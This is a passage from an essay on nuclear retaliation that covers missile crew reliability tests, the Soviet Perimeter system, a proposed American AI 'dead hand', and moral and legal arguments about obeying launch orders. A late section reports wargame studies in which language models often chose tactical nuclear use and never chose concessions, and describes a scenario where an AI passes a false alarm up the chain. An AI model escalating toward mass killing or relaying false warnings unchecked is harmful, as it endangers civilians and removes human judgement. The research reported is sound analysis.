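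The course is good evidence that the Air Force didn't rely on crews who couldn't think about what they were doing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the course was meant to ease officers' concerns about releasing nuclear weapons. An Air Force spokesman, quoted in Probe Ministries' *Air Force Suspends Ethics Class* (2011), said it helped them understand that "what they are embarking on is very difficult". The Air Force would not have needed such a course for officers who had no concerns or couldn't weigh moral reasons.

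But the reasons the course gave were poor support for retaliation. Krieger quotes a slide in which an Air Force captain says that a will to do one's duty without hesitation strengthens deterrence. That is a reason to be willing, before any attack, to retaliate, but Kavka and Lewis both denied that such a reason justifies firing afterwards. The argument about Hiroshima depended on saving lives, which a retaliatory strike might not do. A slide on Augustine said that a just war must not be fought for revenge, although it also listed avenging evil as a just cause. An officer who took the course seriously could have concluded that he should be ready to retaliate and then, after an attack, that he shouldn't do it.

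### Measuring whether crews will fire

The Pentagon tries to measure how reliably crews would carry out a launch order. In November 2020, the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a US Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapons through a Freedom of Information Act request. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examined the parts of the instruction that deal with crews.

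The instruction defines Command and Control Procedures (CCP) reliability as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". It covers the period from the message's transmission to the weapon's release, during which the crew has to receive, decode and authenticate the message and unlock the weapon within a time limit.

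The Air Force and Navy supply the figures. They have to estimate the chance that crews receive the message and the chance that crews then do everything required in time. Each service chooses its own statistical method, such as a moving average or a cumulative total, and Strategic Command approves it. Where possible, a test flight begins with an exercise launch message, so that the test includes the crew's work. The Air Force also runs simulated launches twice a year, in which crews at an operational base go through the whole procedure, including turning their keys, but the missiles stay in their silos.

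The results are secret. The released text does include standards for one radio link, between the missile sites and the aircraft that can launch the missiles. A connection rate of 99% is satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. The text gives no equivalent figure for the crews, so outsiders can't tell whether Strategic Command believes 90% or 99.9% of them would carry out an order.

Strategic Command also leaves the crews out when it calculates weapon system reliability, the probability that a warhead will detonate at its target if the enemy does not interfere. To estimate the chance that a warhead arrives, planners multiply this reliability by the chances that the weapon survives until launch, penetrates enemy defences and doesn't hit the ground on the way. They assume that someone has given a valid order and the crew has carried it out. The services use CCP reliability only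 to find problems and trends.

Hayes illustrates the gap with invented numbers. If a missile is 90% reliable and there is an 85% chance that its crew receives the order and acts on it, the combined figure is 76.5%. He worries that a president who saw only the 90% figure would have too much confidence in a nuclear strike. Hayes found that the overall probability remains unknown, so planners do not seem to combine the two figures anywhere. That weakens a defence they might reasonably offer for keeping the figures separate, which is that machines and people fail for different reasons.

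Peacetime figures may be a poor guide to what would happen in war. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who argued that the command system would behave very differently under attack. Radio links would fail and recover, generators would run out of fuel, and operators would have to improvise. The Air Force can't rehearse this realistically without weakening the strict procedures that prevent an unauthorised launch.

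Crews' willingness to fire is even harder to test than radio links. A refusal would lower CCP reliability just as a broken receiver or a decoding mistake would, since in each case the weapon isn't fired. But crews know that nobody will die in an exercise, so an officer who would refuse in a war has no reason to refuse and good reason to hide his unwillingness. A perfect record over a thousand exercises would show that crews are competent and their equipment works, but it wouldn't rule out every crew refusing a real order.

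The Air Force could get around this only by deceiving the crews. Even then, it would learn only how they responded to an unexplained message on an ordinary day, when their families were safe and no warhead had landed. Crews who had lost their families might be more willing to fire, or might see no point in it. Word of the test would also spread, and any officer who later received a real order could tell himself that it was probably another test. That would make turning the key easier without making him more willing to kill.

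### The secret test in *WarGames*

The best-known version of the popular story that the Air Force once ran such a test and many crews refused is fiction, from the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the opening scene, two officers in an underground launch centre receive a launch order. The senior officer wants to telephone someone for confirmation and can't bring himself to turn his key, so his deputy points a pistol at him. The order was a secret test, and officials learn that 22% of missile commanders failed to launch. They replace the crews with a computer, which later almost starts a nuclear war.

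No known public record, including declassified reports and official testimony, describes such a test, and the figure of 22% comes from the screenplay. The Air Force might have kept a real test secret, but many of the thousands of people who have served on missile crews have since spoken openly about the work.

Cannon's account of the equipment also suggests that a convincing test would have been difficult and dangerous. Crews authenticated a launch order with one-time codes that nobody could look at until they were needed, so a test order would have had to use real codes. Crews also monitored their missiles constantly, so they might well have noticed if the Air Force had disconnected them before the test. But if the missiles had stayed connected, any two crews who passed the test would have launched them.

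The officials in the film decide to remove the crews as soon as they discover that people hesitate. Real officials might reason the same way, although the Air Force kept its crews.

### Burnout and cheating

In November 2013, the Associated Press reported that a draft RAND Corporation study had found signs of burnout in the missile force. Thirteen launch officers had rated how often they felt exhausted, trapped or hopeless on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged 4.4, and the researchers treated 4 or more as burnout. The Associated Press also reported that the court-martial rate in the missile force was more than twice that of the Air Force as a whole.

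Thirteen people are too few to represent the whole force, and the study did not cover whether they would fire. An exhausted officer might follow the checklist because it is easier than thinking, or might no longer believe in the mission enough to carry it out. Still, burnout weakens the idea that crews keep obeying because they believe in the mission.

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drug use. The Air Force eventually took 92 officers off duty, about half of the base's launch officers. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and said nothing. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said that they had cheated to score 100% rather than to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but officers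 felt that they needed perfect scores because commanders used the results to decide promotions.

The cheating shows that peacetime test scores can mislead, and so can any measure of reliability that depends on them. It doesn't show that these officers couldn't have launched their missiles, since most could probably have passed honestly. The cheating also exposed a weakness in the Personnel Reliability Program, which relies on colleagues to report one another. Dozens of officers had kept quiet about cheating that happened around them every month. An officer who privately intended never to fire would be much harder to detect, because he wouldn't have to do anything until the order came.

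### Five crews and two votes

The missile force can tolerate some undetected refusers because any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles.

If each of the five crews has a 70% chance of complying and decides independently, the chance that none complies is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, and the chance that exactly one complies is 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 2.8%. The missiles launch if at least two crews vote to launch, so the order succeeds about 97% of the time. If 22% of crews refused, as in *WarGames*, it would succeed about 99% of the time, and the film's officials would have had little reason to replace the crews.

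If the 85% in Hayes's example is the chance that a single crew acts, a silo squadron would still launch more than 99% of the time under the voting rule, and the combined figure would stay close to 90%. His calculation fits a bomber better, because no other crew can release the bomber's weapons.

All of this depends on the crews deciding independently, and they probably wouldn't. They have the same training and would receive the same message at the same time. Before each shift they attend a briefing on the world situation, so an order that made no sense to one crew would probably puzzle the others too. Voice circuits connect the launch centres, and a crew with doubts might have time to share its doubts with the others.

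Suppose the order seems believable in 80% of cases, and each crew then has an 85% chance of complying. In the other 20%, something about the order seems wrong, and each crew has only a 10% chance. The average is still 70%, but the doubts now tend to affect all the crews at once. The table compares this case with independent crews and shows what happens if an attack has destroyed some launch centres.

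| Crews able to vote | Launch succeeds if crews are independent | Launch succeeds if crews share doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 81% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |

With five crews, shared doubts raise the chance of failure from about 3% to 19%, because the spare crews are likely to refuse when the others do. With only two crews left, shared doubts make a launch more likely, since both crews must comply and they tend to agree. An aircraft might still launch the missiles if the ground crews could not. Even the lowest figure in the table is well above the chance of retaliation needed to deter a cautious attacker, though the president must also give the order.

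The figures for independent crews also apply to an order that authenticates correctly but should never have been sent. Five crews with no suspicions would launch on it about 97% of the time, because the two-vote rule protects against a crew that fires without orders, not against a bad order. If the order seemed wrong to all five, the chance of a launch in this example would fall to about 8%.

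## Retaliation by machine

If a state doubted that its crews would launch, it could let a machine fire the missiles, as the officials in *WarGames* did, and it would not need brainwashed operators. Even a leader who would never order retaliation could build the machine in peacetime, when the threat of retaliation might still prevent a war.

A machine can also replace the president. In the earlier example of a launch chain, crews who always obeyed raised the chance of retaliation only from 36% to 40%. A machine that replaced both the president and the crews would raise it to 80%, the chance that enough weapons and communications survived. That would deter even the desperate attacker, whose threshold was 51%.

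### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

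Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable (so that a rival can't hope to talk or threaten its way out), persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought a well-built doomsday machine might do well on the first five, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. A war might still happen even if the machine made one very unlikely, and the machine would then kill everyone without giving anybody a chance to intervene.

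The earlier payoffs can illustrate his reasoning. A defender willing to retaliate faced a 5% chance of attack and a loss of 110 if attacked, for an expected loss of 5.5. If a doomsday machine cut the chance of attack to 1% but raised the loss to 10,000, the expected loss would rise to 100.

Kahn also considered a "homicide pact machine", which would automatically destroy the enemy instead of the whole world. This is closer to what real states have built or proposed. It would kill fewer people if it failed, but still nobody could stop it.

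### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built a system called Perimeter, which many people call the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist, helped to perfect it, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

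Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into the normal procedure, drawing partly on a book by Yarynich. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If an attack seemed to be under way, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still alive could order a launch or choose not to respond.

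If the leaders were dead, a reserve command post could issue the order, but only under certain conditions, including these three:

1. The leaders had already sent the preliminary command.
2. Nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. The post had established the loss of the leadership and of the General Staff's central command post.

Perimeter would then launch command missiles, which carried radio transmitters. In Blair's account, these would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending launch signals directly to the nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union tested this on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command missile at a test site. The command missile relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual in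 them.

Missiles in silos would launch without any action by their local crews. So the Soviet Union could retaliate even if every silo crew refused, and it didn't need to condition any of them.

### The officers in the bunker

Specialists disagree about whether anyone could still have prevented a launch once the conditions were met. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic, including detecting explosions and preparing the launch order. RAND also calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders.

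Podvig writes that it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had, but he concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. His earlier post, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), says that people often mistake Perimeter, a communication system, for an automatic doomsday machine that the Soviet Union never built. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, adds that former Soviet officials expressed doubts about the system's reliability in declassified interviews, and that some questioned whether it was ever fully deployed.

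Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers and sensors for ground shock, light and air pressure. David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed Yarynich, gave a fuller account in his 2009 history, *The Dead Hand*. In his account, the officers sat in a hardened bunker. Their job was to check that the conditions held and then launch the command missiles, not to consider whether retaliation was worthwhile.

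But the officers might still have considered not launching. Hoffman quotes a Soviet specialist who imagined a young lieutenant colonel in the bunker, with communications gone and the ground shaking. The officer might see no sense in destroying the other half of the world and decide not to launch. The specialist said he wouldn't launch either. He knew the system and was making the original claim about the last people who could stop it, but this is one man's guess about officers who never faced the choice.

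The officers also provided a safeguard. Suppose the leaders had sent the preliminary command during a crisis, and a single bomb then exploded in Moscow by accident. The explosion could kill the leaders, cut communications and trigger the sensors, so all three conditions would be met even though nobody had attacked. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it accidental. An officer could reason the same way, but a machine would fire unless its designers had planned for this case.

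Keeping the officers would not necessarily have made retaliation much less likely. If all three had to agree and each was 95% likely to do so, they would still retaliate about 86% of the time. A state can also choose three people for each shift far more carefully than it can choose the crews of an entire missile force.

Some Soviet officials wanted to remove the last person. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would have activated it in a crisis, and the Soviet Union would have notified its adversary. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among the leaders, and the command system never worked this way.

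Belyakov saw that a threat can deter only a rival who knows about it. Yet the Soviet Union did not tell the United States even the basic principles of its command system, and Blair revealed the first details of Perimeter only in 1993. Perimeter's value may have lain mostly in reassuring Soviet leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's interviews with former Soviet arms officials. In *Wired*, Thompson explained that a leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death could wait when a warning was ambiguous. A system like Perimeter might therefore make a mistaken launch less likely than launch on warning would.

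### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

During the Cold War, the United States dealt with the same problem by delegating launch authority to some commanders. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the country might now need an automated system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president too little time to decide. In their proposal, the president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

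Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and the Soviet system. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that their system, unlike the Soviet one, would assess the incoming attack and select a response instead of just reacting to the loss of the leadership. They also discussed other options, such as mobile missiles that could better survive a first strike, and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions.

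They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch, much as Belyakov had proposed.

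| System | What triggers a launch | Who could stop a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn's doomsday machine | A set number of nuclear explosions | Nobody |
| Perimeter | Explosions and loss of the leadership, after a preliminary command | Probably the duty officers |
| Belyakov's automatic version | Conditions set beforehand, after activation in a crisis | Nobody, unless the leaders switched it off |
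| American proposal in automatic mode | Detection of incoming weapons | People, if the algorithms disagreed or the president switched to manual |

The American proposal has a much riskier trigger than Perimeter. Perimeter's conditions include nuclear explosions, so a faulty satellite alone can't meet them. In automatic mode, the American system could respond to weapons still in flight, which means it would launch on warning without a president's decision. In the earlier example, about 20 in 21 convincing alarms were false.

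War on the Rocks describes a safeguard in which several algorithms of different design assess the same data, and people step in if the algorithms disagree. Suppose each of three algorithms accepts 1 false alarm in 100 as real. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only 1 in a million. But if 1 false alarm in 1,000 is odd enough to fool all three, they will all accept about 1 in 1,000. The algorithms might well share weaknesses, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train them on. Lowther and McGiffin themselves noted that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition, the way it can learn the board game Go.

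Another problem with the Go comparison, O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?*, is that both players in Go can see where every piece is. But before a war, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting started it might destroy the sensors and communications. People would struggle to judge what was happening, and O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better.

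O'Brien also denied that the new weapons had changed much. A hypersonic glider is harder to track than a ballistic missile, but he argued that it takes longer to cover a long distance, giving a president more time. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades, and American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack in any case. He thought mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, or even British-style letters of last resort would protect the ability to retaliate more safely.

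If O'Brien is right about the submarines, the case for speed is weak, because a president needs to respond within minutes only if the response depends on missiles that the attack might destroy. To guarantee retaliation, a state needs weapons that survive the attack and a person or machine able to order their use.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. This supports Kahn's view that an inexorable threat is a strong one, but it doesn't resolve his objection about what happens when the threat fails.

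### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have since said that people will decide on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, and it did not define human control or give either country a way to check on the other.

The following month, the United States added a policy to its annual defence law that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

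Supporters of the proposed American system could argue that a president who chose the responses in advance had kept control of the decision, which might satisfy the wording of the Lima statement. Automatic mode would be much harder to reconcile with the wording of the American law, because nobody would act between the detection of an attack and the order to launch. But the law states a policy, and Congress could change it.

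At a 2022 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Russia did not join them. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who described Perimeter as improved and still working.

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This may mean that officers have standing orders to fire, not that a machine would do it. Either way, the law serves the same purpose as Perimeter, and North Korea announced it, as Belyakov had wanted the Soviet Union to do with Perimeter.

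### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested how large language models, the programs behind chatbots, behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play national leaders. Payne ran 21 two-player games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both models chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

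At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

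The scenarios strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Some instructions also said that an opportunity might not come again, and some described the leader as inclined to take risks. The states were fictional and the games had winners, so a model that used nuclear weapons may have been playing to win, as a person might in a board game.

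Earlier studies, which Payne summarises, also found aggressive behaviour. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

These studies were about escalation between states that still had something to win, not retaliation after deterrence had failed. In the closest result from Payne's games, opposing models de-escalated only 18% of the time after an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. But their countries still existed, and a further strike might have helped them win, so the results can't show whether a model would retaliate when it had nothing left to gain.

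They also don't predict how the American dead hand would behave. War on the Rocks describes a system that would match an attack to a response the president had already chosen, whereas Payne's models made their own choices. If a state let a language model choose, the effect of the deadlines suggests that the state couldn't rely on the model to retaliate, or to hold back, in an untested situation.

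### Deciding before the attack

If retaliation is automatic, the machine's designers and the leader who activates it decide before an attack, when the threat can still prevent one. The machine removes the defender's choice after an attack, which is the starting point of backward induction. Someone who agrees with Lewis that it can be right to intend retaliation but wrong to carry it out could therefore build the machine without having to fire a missile himself.

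This works only if nobody can switch the machine off after the attack. A surviving president who preferred not to retaliate would switch it off if he could, and a rival who expected this would not fear the machine. Perimeter largely avoided the problem because it took over only when the leaders were dead. The American system in automatic mode would avoid it by acting before the president had time to change his mind, which would also leave no time to discover a mistake.

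The people who decide early have time to think and consult others, but they must decide without knowing what will happen. They must specify how many explosions count as an attack, how long a silence means the leaders are dead, and which country to strike. If they overlook something, such as a single accidental explosion, the machine will follow their rule anyway. If the input is false, there may be nobody in the process who can doubt it the way Petrov doubted his satellite report.

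That can happen even if a person still gives the final order. Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025) describes a scenario in which an artificial intelligence in Petrov's place accepts the false report and passes it to the Soviet General Staff. The generals are too far from the warning system's daily work to recognise the error, and they launch. People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement requires, but they no longer have an officer who might tell them the alarm is false.

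## The moral and legal arguments about refusing, obeying and conditioning

A leader who builds a machine in peacetime to retaliate automatically never has to fire a missile himself, but he has arranged for huge numbers of people to die if deterrence fails. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that if retaliating would be wrong, it is also wrong to build a device that forces you to retaliate, as long as there is a real chance of an attack. Dworkin replied that this begs the question, because someone who thinks a leader may accept a small risk of retaliating to prevent an attack will also think he may build the machine. The machine and the sincere threat therefore raise the same moral problem of whether it can be right to commit yourself in advance to doing something wrong.

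### Intending to do wrong

The usual view is that intending to do what you know to be wrong is itself wrong. Kavka called this the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and he thought philosophers rarely argued for it because they took it for granted. He suggested that it seems obvious partly because of how we judge people who plan to do wrong. If a man plans a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer, whereas if he gives up the plan, we think he has corrected a fault. Kavka's other reason was that we tend to treat an intention as the beginning of the act.

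Making a wrongful intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it. Kavka imagined that he had decided to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insulted him again. Even if the neighbour happens not to insult him, Kavka is as bad, or nearly as bad, as he would have been had he carried out the killing.

In his first paradox, Kavka denies the principle. He argues that an agent can be right to form an intention to do something he knows would be wrong to do. His argument relies on the moral premise that a person should do whatever has the best expected results when enough is at stake. To make this premise hard to reject, he limited it to cases where a great deal of harm is in prospect, the most useful act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, and people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent does anything else. Even someone who thinks that killing the innocent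 is always wrong could accept this premise, because forming an intention does not itself kill anyone.

Under Kavka's premise, a defender in a special deterrent situation should form the intention to retaliate. But the risk of doing evil may not be small. In the earlier example, willingness to retaliate made an attack much less likely, but it also raised the chance that the defender would massacre civilians from zero to 5%. It is unclear from the premise whether 5% is small enough.

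He thought that the principle does not apply to deterrent intentions. Normally a person intends to do something because he wants to do it or wants its results, so it makes sense to judge the intention by the act. A deterrer wants the intention for its effect on his rival, and the principle ignores effects of this kind. He may have no wish to carry out the intention, and if it works he never will.

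The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a condition makes an intention acceptable only if it would also make the act acceptable. For example, we may intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because the conviction would make imprisoning him acceptable. If nothing could make it acceptable to massacre civilians, then it is also unacceptable to intend to massacre them if their government attacks us.

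Kenny also discussed a defence of deterrence that a journalist had attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. It was that intending to retaliate might not be immoral if you have a duty to prevent an attack and can be sure of preventing it only by having that intention. A Catholic bishop, B. C. Butler, replied that nobody can intend to respond to something he is certain will never happen, and that nobody can be certain deterrence will work for ever. Kenny found this reply decisive. It refutes the argument from certainty but not Kavka's paradox, which assumes only that deterrence is highly likely to succeed.

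Kenny conceded that leaders may not need to intend to retaliate. Keeping the option open is enough to frighten a rival, and even a president doesn't know what he would do in a real crisis. But Kenny thought that being willing to do an absolute wrong is as bad as intending it, and he found the clearest wrong among the leaders' subordinates. A nation can have the power to destroy a population only if individuals are willing to use it, so everyone in the chain of command must be ready to give or carry out an order to kill millions of non-combatants. He considered soldiering an honourable profession, and he was horrified that willingness to commit mass murder had become a mark of a good serviceman.

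If he is right, an operator is doing wrong even when no order comes. Cardinal Basil Hume, then the leading Catholic bishop in England, had taken a gentler view in 1983. He held that nothing could justify using nuclear weapons against civilians, but that deterrence was tolerable as a step towards disarmament and that the servicemen who maintained it deserved praise. He didn't say what they should do if deterrence failed. Kenny thought this was the question that mattered, and that anyone who sincerely answered "go right on and use it" had murder in his heart. By that test he would have approved of Denis Healey's private decision and condemned James Callaghan's.

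### Whether a state may make the threat

Dworkin reached a conclusion close to Kenny's by a different argument. He first asked whether a state is entitled to make the threat, and held that if it is, it needs no separate moral permission to carry it out.

He gave the example of a government announcing that all drunk drivers must pay into a fund for accident victims, even if they have hurt nobody. This seems fair because drivers have been warned, can avoid the fine, and have no right to drive drunk. Threatening leaders who are considering a nuclear attack seems fair for the same reasons. But the threat also endangers a child in the enemy's capital, who can't prevent the attack and has done nothing wrong.

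A state might argue that its threat also benefits foreign civilians, since fear of nuclear war may prevent conventional wars that would kill them. Dworkin doubted that anyone had evidence for this. Even with evidence, the state would be imposing a risk on people for their own good, against their will and without giving them any control over how it used its power.

Dworkin also thought it matters whether a state aims at civilians or only foresees their deaths. He imagined two devices, each able to deflect half of all incoming missiles. The first sends them to the enemy's cities, and the second sends them back to where they were launched, which may also be near a city. The two might kill equally many civilians. But if the enemy dispersed its urban population, the owner of the first device would have to aim at wherever people had gone, or the threat would lose its force, while the owner of the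 second would have no reason to care where they went. The first device protects its owner by putting civilians in danger, and Dworkin thought that ordinary nuclear deterrence does the same.

A government could try to escape this objection by aiming at something other than cities. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, describes in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* (2024) how Britain moved its declared aim from Soviet cities to the "sources of Soviet state power". Freedman thinks this didn't solve the moral problem, because so many of the targets were near people that the strikes would still have killed large numbers of them. Michael Quinlan, a devout Catholic, was the British official who did most to shape his country's case for deterrence. He believed that deterrence depended on practically unlimited destruction, so he couldn't easily claim that a restrained strike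 would be enough.

### Pruss's maze

In *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, the philosopher Pruss (2025) assumes that all-out nuclear retaliation is wrong and asks whether a leader may acquire a disposition to retaliate this way if he is morally certain that he will never have to. Pruss used to think he may not, but changed his mind because of a thought experiment.

Pruss discusses a case in which you are trapped in a deadly maze, with headphones that connect you to an expert you are morally certain is benevolent. If you do whatever he says at once, you will get out. If you stop to think, you will probably be too slow. It seems right to make yourself obey blindly, but you would then shoot an innocent person if the expert told you to, so you have acquired a disposition to do wrong in some circumstances. Pruss concludes that acquiring such a disposition can be permissible if you are morally certain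 that those circumstances won't arise.

Pruss thinks the obvious reply, that obeying the expert is normally harmless while all-out retaliation is always wrong, exaggerates the difference. Retaliation might be permissible if nearly all of a country's arsenal had been destroyed and the few remaining missiles were aimed only at military targets. A person in the maze might also have to obey orders that look wrong, such as striking what seems to be a small child but is really a killer robot.

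The argument depends heavily on moral certainty. Pruss asks what follows if there is a 10% chance that the expert isn't benevolent, and says he isn't sure. No leader could be morally certain that deterrence will never fail, so the maze gives only limited support to the real policy. The maze may apply better to the crews, who have to act quickly on the word of someone they can't see.

Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part II*, discusses a leader who threatens to retaliate but doesn't intend to. Suppose a plainly unarmed thief grabs your phone, and you point a realistic toy pistol at him and shout at him to drop it. Pruss thinks this deceives the thief without lying to him. If the thief runs and you don't shoot, he can't complain that you broke your word, because a threat isn't a promise. Pruss also considers whether a bluffing leader wrongly gives himself a wicked reputation. He suggests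 that the leader may not, since the threat can work even if the rival thinks it only moderately likely that the leader means it.

Quinlan objected to a policy of bluffing on practical grounds. Freedman quotes him as doubting that many thousands of people could keep up demanding careers in the "known absence" of any serious plan for use. This objection depends on those people knowing that there is no such plan, so it doesn't apply to a president who keeps the bluff to himself.

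### What could justify firing

These arguments mostly assume that retaliation would be wrong. Someone who thinks it could be right may defend it as punishment. Leaders who order a nuclear attack surely deserve to suffer for it, and Dworkin allowed that a person might carry out a threat simply because the other side deserves the sanction. But a missile kills whoever lives near its target. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis called most of the people whom American missiles would kill the enemy's "slaves", who obeyed their rulers out of fear. He noted that citizens of a democracy accept some responsibility for what their government does, so Soviet revenge on Americans would have fallen on more deserving people than American revenge on Soviet subjects. Soviet revenge would still have killed infants, who had no such responsibility.

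Protecting the survivors is a better reason to retaliate, since on Lewis's view a president could never know that a strike on the enemy's remaining missiles was hopeless. Kenny answered that a limited strike on an enemy with most of its arsenal intact might provoke it into firing the rest. The enemy would bear most of the blame for the resulting deaths, but a government that foresaw them and struck anyway would bear some. The force of this objection depends on what the enemy has left. If it has already fired everything, a strike could neither provoke nor prevent another attack.

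Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has proposed rules that would allow only some retaliation. According to the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Ethics*, he would forbid a nuclear response if a conventional weapon could do the same job, or if the response would be disproportionate or cause widespread damage to civilians. These rules might permit a strike on remote missile silos but not revenge on a city. *Nuclear Ethics* objects that adversaries might see such limits as close to a bluff. This may not matter much if the attacker is cautious, since a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter a cautious attacker.

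A defender might also retaliate to keep faith with a policy that had protected people for decades. Dworkin mentioned keeping one's word as a possible motive. But it's hard to say to whom the defender owes this. The attacker would be glad to see the threat forgotten. The defender's own citizens may have relied on the threat, but they relied on it to prevent an attack, and many of them are now dead. Promising to do something seriously wrong doesn't usually make it right either. A hired killer's contract, for example, doesn't justify the killing. Loyalty to the policy could strengthen the case for a strike that was already permissible, but it can't create a duty to kill foreign civilians for no other benefit.

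A more practical version of this reason is that if a nuclear attack goes unanswered, other states may conclude that threats of retaliation are empty, and someone may attack again in another decade. This would give even a ruined country a reason to retaliate, but retaliating would mean killing civilians as a lesson to third parties, which is what Dworkin objected to in the original threat.

### Unlawful orders and reprisals

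An operator who has settled the moral question must still consider the law. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one bears the risk of being wrong about its legality. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A service member who carries out an illegal order can use obedience as a defense, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Military courts applied this test to William Calley, an army lieutenant who said he had been following orders when he killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and upheld his conviction.

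Britain and France, unlike the United States, Russia and China, belong to the International Criminal Court. Its statute lets defendants accused of some war crimes plead that they were following orders, but not if the order was manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

Calley could see that his victims were villagers, but an American missile officer can't tell an illegal order to destroy a city from a lawful order to destroy a silo. He could suspect illegality only from the circumstances, such as a launch order arriving on an ordinary day with no alert. Once nuclear weapons had hit his country, the circumstances would suggest that the order was lawful. The rule on manifestly unlawful orders is therefore least useful to an operator who is ordered to retaliate, which is the situation in dispute.

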